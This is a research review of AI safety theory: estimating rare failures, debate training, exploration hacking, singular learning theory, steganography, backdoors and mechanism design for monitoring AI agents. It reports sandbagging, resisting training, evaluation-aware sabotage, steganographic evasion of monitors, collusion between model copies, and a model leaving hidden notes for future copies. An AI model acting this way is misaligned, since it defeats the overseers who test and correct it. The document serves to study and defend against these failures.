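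*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Finding a catastrophic output by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

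The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Debate has the same problem when evidence comes from a single source, but here the explanation of the network is supposed to reveal the connection between the conditions.

ARC's guiding idea is the matching sampling principle. In simplified form, it says that for every type of network $M$, there is an estimator that reads the weights and a short explanation of their structure, and estimates the average output. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator should take no longer than running the network on about $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, and its squared error should be at most

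$$\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)],$$

which is what averaging those runs would achieve. In the full version, the estimator has to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could just state the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, out of $2^n$ possible ones. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator that has no explanation for the pattern, and would otherwise estimate 0, counts only the cases it has checked and returns $100/2^n$. It may return 1 only if an explanation gives a reason for that average.

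A method that only matched random sampling would not be much use for estimating the probability of catastrophes. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that for very rare events, a guess of zero is already extremely accurate in absolute terms. If the true probability is $10^{-18}$ and there is time for a million runs, the principle allows a squared error of $10^{-24}$, while a guess of zero has a squared error of only $10^{-36}$. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. This is a further assumption that the principle doesn't imply.

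The first results concern networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a 2026 refinement of cumulant propagation, a method ARC introduced in 2022, and applies it to multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. The method tracks means, variances and more complicated correlations from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. For wide networks, the paper reports more accurate estimates than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC has also demonstrated the method on low-probability outputs, and has found methods that compete with sampling for several other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

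But a random network has learned nothing, so it can't have learned to deceive anyone. ARC accepts that its methods must handle trained networks to be useful in practice. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on one narrow case, a very wide two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer. For larger networks, it proposes building up explanations during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. This would give the estimator the kind of information that the defender in the backdoor game lacks.

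If all of this worked, developers could train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe was acceptably low, as the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes. They would also need a reliable way to recognise catastrophic outputs, which a sufficiently capable model might disguise, and an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it. Such training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, even if the actual probability of catastrophe stays the same.

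## Learning theory and information theory: whether training reaches the behaviour that theorems describe

The theorems about debate describe players at or near an equilibrium. Training starts far from one and makes small changes to billions of weights, so a developer also needs a reason to think that training will reach one. In Guan and Hou's experiment, training did not reach an equilibrium.

According to UK AISI's summary, learning theory can tell us when training gets close to the best result, "but only if everything is convex". A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path ends at the same lowest level. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and a downhill path may end in one that is well above the lowest.

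In a game, even a simple shape may not be enough. Suppose Alice picks a number $x$, Bob picks a number $y$, and Bob pays Alice $xy$. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players repeatedly take a small step in the direction that most improves their own payoff, $x$ becomes $x+\eta y$ and $y$ becomes $y-\eta x$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Then

$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

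so every step takes them further from the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$, they circle around it and are about 145 times further away after 1,000 steps. Theorists have remedies for games like this, such as keeping the numbers within bounds, shrinking the steps and averaging each player's choices over the whole run. These don't carry over automatically to neural networks, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one.

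UK AISI asks whether there is a critical learning rate (step size) that guarantees debate training converges to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. No fixed step size works in the game above, so a guarantee would probably also require restricting the game or the training method. UK AISI also asks for learning algorithms that provably approach an equilibrium when players face new opponents every round, with a bound on how far their payoffs can fall short. Nobody seems to have proved either result for networks that learn by debate.

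### When a model chooses where to fail

Suppose training converges, and a theorem guarantees good behaviour on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tasks. Standard learning theory treats the failures as randomly spread over the tasks. UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a model that controls which tasks it fails on.

Let $p$ be the share of tasks on which a failure would be catastrophic. If failures are random, the model fails on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these critical tasks. If it saves its failures for them, it can fail on up to $\min(1,\varepsilon/p)$ of them. For $\varepsilon=0.1\%$:

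| Critical tasks | Failure rate on critical tasks if failures are random | Highest possible rate if the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 or fewer | 0.1% | 100% |

Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks a year, 20 of which are changes to the software that monitors it, and the theorem allows 100 failures. If the failures are random, there is a 2% chance that any of the 20 changes goes wrong. A strategic agent can sabotage all 20 and use only a fifth of the allowed failures. Someone who checks 1,000 tasks at random has only an 18% chance of checking at least one that was sabotaged.

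Lowering $\varepsilon$ would solve this, but it would take much more training. To guarantee a failure rate of 0.1% on those 20 tasks whatever the agent does, $\varepsilon$ would have to be one in five million. If the error fell as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ rounds of training, that would take 25 trillion rounds, compared with a million when failures are random.

Training on critical tasks more often takes far fewer resources. If they made up half of the distribution the theorem covers, the worst case would be 0.2%. But the developer must then know which tasks are critical, and a capable agent may notice opportunities that nobody listed.

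UK AISI mentions averaging over a large number of outputs, so that no single response has much effect. This helps with random failures, but not much if every copy of the model sabotages the same task.

The agenda also includes the question of whether an agent could decline unsafe or low-confidence tasks while its overseers learn as much as possible and the total loss stays bounded. Abstention seems better suited to honest mistakes than to sabotage, since a saboteur may be confident about what it is doing.

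UK AISI also wants an algorithm that copes with "trap" states, from which there is no recovery, even when its assumptions about the environment are slightly wrong. Learning theorists usually measure regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best strategy, and try to show that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is impossible if one of two identical buttons destroys everything, because any learner that has to press one will be wrong half the time. The learner seems to need some advance information, such as from a human who can say which button is dangerous.

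A model that met the agenda's draft definition of honesty could not choose where to fail, but nobody has shown that any training method produces such a model.

### Withholding good moves from training

Reinforcement learning is also vulnerable to exploration hacking, because the model generates its own training data. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally by two conditions. First, on a non-negligible share of the training questions, the model almost never produces the behaviour that the developer wants to reinforce. Second, the model is capable of that behaviour, and might show it on a similar question or after a small change to its weights. The second condition distinguishes withholding the behaviour from being unable to produce it.

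Convergence proofs for reinforcement learning typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every relevant situation. A language model usually satisfies this assumption in theory, because it gives every possible text some probability, but that probability can be too small for the assumption to hold in practice.

Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the model currently gives the good answer with probability $p$. The simplest policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded answers more likely, raises the log-odds of the good answer at rate $p(1-p)$. While $p$ is small, this means

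$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx p^2,$$

so getting from a starting probability $p_0$ to one half takes time of about $1/p_0$. That is roughly 100 units if the model starts at 1%, and a billion if it starts at one in a billion. The theorem about the long run is still true, but no developer will train for that long.

For debate, this means a debater could have learned a counterargument that exposes a lie but never use it. Training would then fail even if every strategy that maximises reward is safe, so a better reward wouldn't fix the problem.

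### Can models do it?

In *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to hold back on biosecurity questions. It then resisted further reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers.

Jang and colleagues extended this to programming and to models that hold back only in some contexts. In one experiment, the model wrote faulty code when a task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of tests without the sign and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning barely changed the 20% pass rate, but a version with weaker initial training recovered much of its ability. In a biosecurity experiment with a search tool, the model improved in ordinary contexts but got worse in contexts it treated as evaluations, although training rewarded accuracy in both.

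Instructions alone didn't produce lasting resistance. When the model was prompted to underperform at writing code for graphics processors, reinforcement learning restored its performance within 100 steps. The specially trained version's performance stayed low for more than 500 steps.

The type of reward also mattered. The algorithm in these experiments compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce if all the attempts get the same reward. Coding tasks with many tests give partial credit, so attempts differ in score, and Jang and colleagues found that training on such tasks was harder for models to resist than training on multiple-choice questions. Developers can use this finding when they design evaluations.

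They also found that these models were easy to detect. A second model that saw only the final outputs could distinguish them from models that were simply weak. Adding moderate random noise to the weights briefly improved performance in the suppressed context, which would be strange for a model that was simply weak. In the programming case, training on good answers restored the ability within about 100 steps, even though the answers came from a smaller model. Such training avoids the exploration problem, but it needs examples that somebody has checked, and these may not exist for superhuman work.

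These results cover one model family and one training algorithm, with models that researchers had deliberately taught to resist. They show that a strategy of holding back can survive reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues tested whether models would adopt such a strategy on their own by letting 12 leading models discover information about their supposed training in files. Another AI model classified 17.9% of the responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23.3% when they contained the most. When the information was in the prompt instead, exploration hacking was rare at the lowest level of information. Many models reasoned about training without acting on it. These were single episodes, so no model had to keep up the behaviour while its weights changed. The models tested, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro, were also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

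More recent evidence is a little more worrying. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted and in environments that didn't mention training, that its present actions might reinforce similar actions in future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model with other goals could reason in the same way. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward, and they urge developers to look for it throughout training. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about its tests could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

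UK AISI asks whether standard ways of encouraging exploration, such as a bonus for varied answers, can prevent exploration hacking without making training much slower. Such a bonus may not work, since a model can vary its answers in every other way and still avoid a particular behaviour.

Another of its proposals, which looks more useful for debate, is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it was playing as well as it could. But the test depends on the other debater also playing as well as it can. If both are copies of the same model, they may withhold the same moves.

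### Why neural networks need a different statistics

UK AISI thinks showing convergence will probably require some understanding of a model's internals, and it is optimistic about using singular learning theory to gain that understanding. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models where ordinary statistical theory fails.

Ordinary statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different behaviour. As data accumulate, a Bayesian learner (one that updates probabilities over all settings) then settles on a single setting, with a bell-shaped uncertainty that shrinks around it. This assumption fails for a tiny network that computes $f(x)=abx$. If the right answer is $6x$, the settings $a=2$, $b=3$ and $a=1$, $b=6$ both give it, and no amount of data can distinguish them. The usual formulas use the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely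 the data determine each combination of parameters. Here the matrix has no inverse, and the same is true of neural networks generally.

Singular learning theory instead asks how much room there is around a solution. Consider all nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $t$ of the trained model's. As $t$ shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly like $t^\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Let $u$ and $v$ be changes to two parameters:

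- If the loss rises by $u^2+v^2$, the allowed region is a disc of area $\pi t$. Making $t$ 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller, so $\lambda=1$.
- If it rises by $(u+v)^2$, changes that cancel out cost nothing. The region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt t$, so making $t$ 100 times smaller makes it only ten times smaller, and $\lambda=1/2$.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) use the second example to explain the idea in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. In general, each direction in which the loss rises like a parabola adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, each direction in which it rises only as $u^4$ adds 1/4, and a direction in which it does not change adds nothing. A solution with a lower $\lambda$ is simpler, in the sense that the data have to determine less about it.

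This matters for training because a Bayesian learner balances accuracy against simplicity. After $n$ examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss. Suppose a crude solution has $L=0.05$ and $\lambda=10$, and a better one has $L=0.01$ and $\lambda=100$. The learner prefers the crude solution until about 22,500 examples, then jumps to the better one. So the theory predicts sudden changes, and says that a learner can sit at an inferior solution for a long time because it is simple.

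Real training uses gradient descent, not Bayesian updating, and the link between the two is still a conjecture with experimental support. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. The researchers, from Oxford and Timaeus, an organisation that works on singular learning theory, tested the extension on an agent looking for cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and placed uniformly at random in the rest. The agent first learned to wander up and left, then to head for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated $\lambda$ rose.

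Convergence arguments for debate need this kind of theory because it describes agents that stop short of the best strategy. But like older guarantees, it assumes that the data cover every course of action a candidate strategy might take. If the agent collecting data takes some action once in a million times, and the candidate always takes it, each such observation gets a weight of a million in the estimate. Exploration hacking would make those estimates useless in practice.

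### From a toy grid to language models

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large language model, so researchers must check their estimates indirectly. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared estimates with how far a model can be compressed before its loss rises by a set amount. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. When they compressed models by storing each weight less precisely, the relationship was linear over much of training.

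A second tool, the susceptibility, measures how some property of the model would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a given example. The naive method would be to retrain the model for every example. Researchers instead sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model and compute

$$\chi_z(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_z-L\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the property, $\ell_z$ is the loss on example $z$, and $L$ is the average loss. Suppose $\phi$ is the error on some test. If the altered versions that do unusually well on $z$ also tend to do well on the test, the covariance is positive and $\chi$ is negative, so more examples like $z$ should reduce the test error.

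*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 pieces of text in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. The texts fell into 510 interpretable clusters. For example, the model responded differently to a full stop inside a number than to one that ended a statement. Half the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a more established method for interpreting networks. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

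The agenda's question about using susceptibilities to choose training data now has a practical example in *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) of Resolution, which Timaeus has since joined. Reward models, which score answers to predict what people prefer, tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to reweight each training example for a reward model with 9 billion parameters, then retrained the model.

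| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer is also longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between the first and last rows fell from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style, but it didn't become more accurate overall. The targets also came from the benchmark in the table, although accuracy on another benchmark fell by only 1.4 points. The same weights worked on models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without recalculation. As a side effect, performance collapsed on questions about safety that the model should answer, which Wang and colleagues traced to a small class of training examples.

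This partly answers the agenda's question, though for a bias that a benchmark can measure. A developer worried about deception has no test that reveals deceptive behaviour, so there is no obvious $\phi$ to use.

The most careful large-scale check, by Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, is less favourable. They studied how a one-billion-parameter Pythia model matches brackets. They identified the parts responsible by intervening on them, then measured the shape of the loss around all 144 components at 154 points in training. When a component became more important to the task, the loss around it usually became steeper, with a median correlation of 0.51. But much of this relationship was a trend across the whole model, and a count of the constrained directions did not track the growth of the bracket-matching parts once they had formed.

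They also found a problem with the usual way of estimating $\lambda$. The method samples parameter settings that should be close to the trained ones, but at this scale the samples moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to avoid this, the estimate reflected only the prior. The correlation with compression suggests that the usual estimates measure something real, though perhaps not the local quantity in the theorems.

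Developers also cannot yet use any of this to tell whether training has stopped at a merely local equilibrium. The learning coefficient describes the area around the current solution, so a debater could have the same coefficient whether or not it has missed a much better strategy far away.

### What a model can hide in its text

Even a model that withholds nothing in training may pass messages that its monitors can't read. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks for limits on steganography, which means hiding a message in innocent-looking text.

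A work it recommends, by the cryptographer Christian Cachin, gives a formal definition. Let $P$ be the distribution of innocent texts and $Q$ the distribution of texts with hidden messages. The relative entropy $\delta = D(P\Vert Q)$ measures, in bits, how different they are. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction $2^{-\delta}$ of the hidden messages, which is 99.3% for $\delta=0.01$. If $\delta=0$, no monitor can do better than guessing, however much computing power it has.

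A perfectly hidden message can contain about as many bits as the text has entropy, which measures how much free choice there is in the wording. If a 200-word reply leaves two bits of choice per word, it can hide 400 bits, or fifty characters at eight bits each, so the bound isn't very reassuring. It also assumes that the monitor knows $P$. For a language model, $P$ would be what an honest version of the model would have written, and nobody has that for comparison.

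UK AISI therefore also asks about practical limits. Strong steganography usually takes a longer chain of computation than a language model performs for each word, and it is unclear whether training would ever reward learning it. These limits are somewhat reassuring for models that only write text. A model that can run code could call an encryption program, though a monitor may detect this. The agenda also cites two experiments from 2025 in which models developed ciphers on their own.

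Paraphrasing is a possible defence. Let $M$ be the hidden message, $X$ the model's text and $Y$ the paraphrase. Information theory guarantees that

$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. In other words, rewriting a text can't add information about the message. How much it removes depends on where the message is. In the earlier example with eight equally good plans and 1,000 wordings of each, an answer can carry about 13 bits. A perfect paraphraser removes the ten bits in the wording but leaves the three in the choice of plan, because changing the plan would change the advice. A useful bound would have to say how much free choice remains in the *meaning* of an answer, which is the same difficulty that defeats hashing in unexploitable search.

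The agenda also includes the problem of turning a weak sign of steganography into strong evidence. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 has a hidden message, and a test flags 90% of those and 5% of innocent ones. A flagged transcript then has less than a 2% chance of containing a message. If three independent tests all flag it, the chance is 85%. But if all three tests wrongly flag the same innocent transcripts, the chance is still under 2%. Asking a model three times to translate its own reasoning would probably not count as three independent tests.

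### What an inspector can get out of a model

A model's weights can contain information about a backdoor that nobody can extract. In the earlier example of a model triggered by the factors of a 617-digit number, the conditional entropy $H(x^*\mid\theta)$ of the trigger $x^*$ given the weights $\theta$ is zero, yet nobody can work the trigger out. Useful limits on what an inspector can extract therefore have to account for the inspector's computing power, as the defendability results of Christiano and colleagues do.

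UK AISI asks whether further training can remove a backdoor, and the evidence is mixed. Jang and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which reinforcement learning without the trigger largely failed to remove a backdoor, and another in which reinforcement learning largely recovered abilities that a model showed only when given a password. In their own experiments, reinforcement learning often failed, but good examples quickly restored performance, including on prompts that contained the trigger. Jang and colleagues knew the trigger, but a developer who doesn't may spend the whole training budget on inputs where the model already behaves well.

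Theorists could also find out how general the threat is. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor from someone who can read a network's weights, but their method needs a network with special algebraic structure, including cosine functions that ordinary language models don't use in this way. The agenda asks for a method that imposes less structure. If one exists, a backdoor could be just as hard to find in the weights of a more ordinary network.

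## Game theory and economic theory: incentives for agents with limited computation

Limits on computing power can prevent an inspector from finding a backdoor, and they can also reverse the outcome of a game. To predict how powerful AI systems will behave, researchers can extrapolate from current models, work out the best strategies for players with unlimited computing power, or do the same for players with limited computing power. UK AISI asks for better approaches, partly because these three can give very different answers.

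### The factoring game

Alice names a whole number, and Bob wins a prize if he can find its prime factors. If he fails, Alice wins. Bob always wins if he has unlimited computing power. In practice, Alice would multiply two very large primes and Bob would be unable to factor the product.

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) captures this by making a player's winnings shrink as the player computes, so that after $t$ steps they are worth $(1-\delta)^t$ of their original value. Suppose the prize halves in value every second and Bob needs 40 seconds to find the factors. Winning would be worth about a trillionth of the original prize, so he does better to give up at once and take the loser's small payoff. With a computer 100 times faster, he needs 0.4 seconds and keeps 76% of the prize. If the players' discount rates are not too different, there is an equilibrium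 where Alice wins exactly when she can quickly generate numbers that are hard to factor on average.

A developer who assumes that agents have unlimited computing power will overestimate some risks and underestimate others. With unlimited computing power, a misaligned system would find every hole in its restrictions, but an honest debater would also find every flaw in a dishonest argument. In practice, an honest debater can fail to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

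Limited computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors when choosing at random takes effort. Against a random opponent, always playing rock does just as well on average and saves the effort. But then the opponent should always play paper, and so on. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) shows that a game can lack an equilibrium even when every player has a fixed time limit.

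*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives conditions that guarantee an equilibrium. One is that randomising takes no extra computation, which is nearly true of language models because they usually generate text partly at random anyway. The possible lack of an equilibrium therefore seems unlikely to undermine debate.

UK AISI also asks what "more capable" should mean in theories of scalable oversight. Fortnow and Santhanam treat it as having a faster computer. But one debater may know something the other could not work out however much extra time it had, and the theorem about prover-estimator debate doesn't protect Bob in that case.

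### Rules that make the truth pay

Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that self-interested players bring about the outcome the designer wants. For example, if the highest bidder in a sealed auction pays only the second-highest bid, everyone does best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies mechanism design to AI agents whose aims and abilities the developer doesn't know. The Alignment Project funds their work. One of the paper's abstract examples could describe a software review. Two models check an update that has a 50% chance of being safe. Neither finds a fault if the update is safe, and one of them, at random, finds the fault if it is faulty. Each model's goal is to get the developer to release the update, whether or not it is safe.

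The developer releases the update only if both models report that it is clean, and scores each model by comparing the two reports:

| A model's report | Score if the other reports "clean" | Score if the other reports "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Faulty" | 1 | −1 |

The developer also subtracts from each model's reward whatever that model gains from a release. If the other model is honest, a model that found the fault scores 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying, because the other must have found nothing. If a model found nothing, there is a 2/3 chance that the other found nothing either, so the model averages 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for raising a false alarm. Honesty earns 2/9 more in both cases, although the developer never inspects the software.

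Bergemann and colleagues prove that scores like these can induce any policy the agents can carry out. The proof assumes that the developer can make rewards as large as necessary, that each possible type of agent has different beliefs about the other agents, and that the developer knows those beliefs. They describe the result as a benchmark.

### When tests reward failure

Bergemann and colleagues also study sandbagging, in which a strong system fails a test on purpose. A weak system cannot pretend to be strong, because it cannot pass a test beyond its ability. Suppose a developer would let a weak system spend up to £750 without permission but a strong one only £700, because strong systems are more biased. The strong system can then get the higher limit by failing the test.

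In the model, if bias rises with ability, testing gives the developer no advantage over setting one limit for every system. If bias falls with ability, the developer can do as well as if it knew each system's ability and bias. This is a problem for safety policies that place tighter restrictions on more capable models, because they reward underperformance unless the developer can detect it another way.

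Another of their models has a weak monitor that can see how biased a strong system is but doesn't know the right action. Suppose the right action is a number between 0 and 1, the monitor would like a result 0.1 too high, and the strong system is either unbiased or would like a result 0.3 too high. If the chance of bias is below about 9%, the developer should let the monitor only approve or reject the system. Between about 9% and 12%, the monitor should choose which actions to permit, and above about 12%, it should set the system's rewards. Giving the monitor more power corrects more of the system's bias but replaces it with the monitor's own.

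The developer can avoid this trade-off with a special menu of rewards, even without knowing the monitor's exact bias. If the monitor misreports the system's bias, the reward gives the system an incentive to take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes, so the monitor reports truthfully. But honest mistakes also lead to extreme actions. If the monitor misjudges the bias by 0.05, the system takes one 5% of the time, which would be unacceptable if such actions were dangerous.

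### Scores with side effects

Developers might also reward an agent for stating its confidence accurately, and let it act alone only when its stated confidence is high. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies the conflict between these two uses of stated confidence. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the agent is 85% confident. Under the usual squared-error penalty, claiming 90% lowers its expected score by only 0.0025 points. An agent that values acting alone at more than 0.0025 points will exaggerate.

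UK AISI asks what to reward when a forecast changes the outcome. Suppose that if a forecaster gives a bank a 20% chance of failing, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 20% of the time. If the forecaster says 95%, depositors start a run and the bank fails 95% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average squared-error penalty is 0.16 for the first and 0.0475 for the second. The forecaster therefore gets a better score by giving the forecast that causes the run.

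### Actions that nobody listed

A developer may not know everything an agent can do. UK AISI cites a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed that an employer in this position does best by paying a fixed share of the results. Suppose a worker gets 10% of profits and could produce £100 of profit through effort that costs them £5, leaving them £5 better off. The worker will switch to an action the employer doesn't know about only if it also leaves them at least £5 better off. That action must therefore produce at least £50 of profit, of which the employer keeps at least £45.

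The argument fails if the unlisted action is sabotage that the worker values for its own sake. UK AISI asks which rules are best when such actions are possible and safer rules make the agent less useful. Bergemann and colleagues leave robustness to unknown actions for future work.

One proposal is to train agents to give little weight to future rewards. Suppose an agent loses 1 point now by seizing a server and gains 10 points ten steps later. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, the later gain is worth about 3.5 points now. If each step halves it, the gain is worth 0.01 points, so the agent has no reason to seize the server. But it also has no reason to start a useful project that takes ten steps. UK AISI asks how such training changes the balance between safety and usefulness.

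### Hiding whether a test is real

Information design takes the rules of a game as given and changes what the players know. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) applies it to a misaligned agent that behaves well only in tests. If the agent can recognise tests, it will pass them all and misbehave after release. The developer therefore makes the tests look exactly like real work and erases the agent's memory after each one.

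Suppose the developer releases the agent only if it behaves well in all $N$ tests. A misaligned agent gains $R$ from misbehaving after release, loses 1 from behaving well after release, and gets 0 if the developer never releases it. It cannot tell the situations apart, so it must behave well with the same probability $p$ in each. Its expected payoff is

$$p^N\left[(1-p)R-p\right],$$

which is highest at

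$$p=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

For $R=1$, this gives:

| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 45% | 0.08% |

The agent could pass every test by always behaving well, but it would then behave well after release too, and it would rather never be released than do that.

If misbehaving is worth much more to the agent, the developer can sometimes use this to encourage good behavior. For $R=9$, a developer who commits in advance to a pass mark just below 90% can get the agent to behave well almost 90% of the time, even after release. This could be worthwhile if mistakes do little harm, but not if misbehaving one time in ten could be catastrophic.

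Chen and colleagues also prove that tests are useless if the agent remembers everything and the developer cannot commit to a testing policy. If the agent's memory is erased, tests can screen out misaligned agents even without that commitment.

The agent may receive some clues about whether a situation is real, as long as every clue also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. A signal that testers cannot imitate, such as the factors of the 617-digit number in the earlier example, would break this condition. The results also assume that the agent sticks to the plan it would have chosen in advance, although theorists disagree about how an agent with erased memory should reason.

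Similarly, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should use game theory to check safety cases based on tests. Passed tests are weak evidence of safety without an argument that a strategic system would have failed some of them.

### What has no human counterpart

Some economic problems carry over to AI almost unchanged. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares a reward function to a contract, since neither can cover every situation. But an employer has to pay for incentives, while a developer can increase the rewards in training at no cost. This makes the very large rewards in Bergemann and colleagues' theorem less unrealistic for AI than for people.

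Collusion between copies of the same model is a bigger problem. In the software review, honest models score 2/3 on average. If both always report "clean", each scores 7/9, and the developer releases every faulty update. Two independent models could not keep this up, because either could raise its score to 1 by reporting "faulty". But copies of one model may follow the same policy without communicating, and they score higher if that policy is to always report "clean" than if it is honesty. The theorem shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, which doesn't rule out collusion, and Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing it to later work.

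Separate AI systems can also collude. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above competitive levels. AI agents might also be able to read each other's source code. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player normally does best by betraying the other, but two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate if each is written to cooperate only with an identical program. UK AISI therefore asks which definition of equilibrium suits AI systems, and how independent two models must be for one to monitor the other.

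Erasable memory also allows new kinds of agreement. A human buyer cannot credibly promise to forget an idea, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) suggests that a seller could show an invention to a buyer's AI agent inside secure hardware that deletes the information if the two sides don't agree on a price. This works only if the agent keeps no record of the invention. Hadfield and Koh report that in one safety test, Anthropic's Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for future copies.

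Developers can also change an AI system's objectives. UK AISI points out that economic models usually treat a player's objectives as fixed, whereas an AI system that detects it is in training may act to avoid having its objectives changed. Bergemann and colleagues' framework covers a single round of reports and actions, while *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) considers repeated interactions, where an agent's behaviour affects its later permissions and rewards.

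### Does an AI system have stable preferences?

Incentives work only on an agent that has preferences, and the designer usually needs to know something about those preferences. If developers knew a model's preferences and knew they would stay the same, much of the alignment problem would already be solved.

Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models made choices consistent with maximising some fixed goal, but also work that challenges the idea that their preferences are stable. They conclude that economists can't simply apply their models of people to AI agents.

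Bergemann and colleagues reply that "preferences" can be shorthand for consistent behaviour, just as economists design auctions without understanding the brain. They expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more consistent. They suggest reading their results as applying to a given prompt, since measured preferences can depend on the prompt. They add that the analysis can apply even if a system doesn't plan to deceive anyone, because if developers retrain systems whenever they catch misconduct, the misconduct that remains will be the kind they don't catch.

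The developer also doesn't need to know an agent's exact preferences. In the software review, suppose a release is worth $v$ to each model, but the developer assumes it is worth 1. A model that finds a fault will still report it as long as $v-1$ is less than 2/9. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 1,000, $v$ can be as high as about 223. Larger rewards therefore protect against larger mistakes about preferences, but only if the reward is worth something to the model, which is uncertain.

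Some of the other results require more specific knowledge. For example, Bergemann and colleagues show how to make two biased agents compete so that both act almost exactly as the developer wants. But the developer must know a formula for calculating one agent's bias from the other's, and nobody has such a formula for real models.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) avoid most of this by considering only the best and worst cases. Suppose a treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. A doctor gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each treated wrongly, so without more information the best choice is to treat nobody. The doctor can use an AI system that predicts who will benefit, based on a trait that 40% of patients have.

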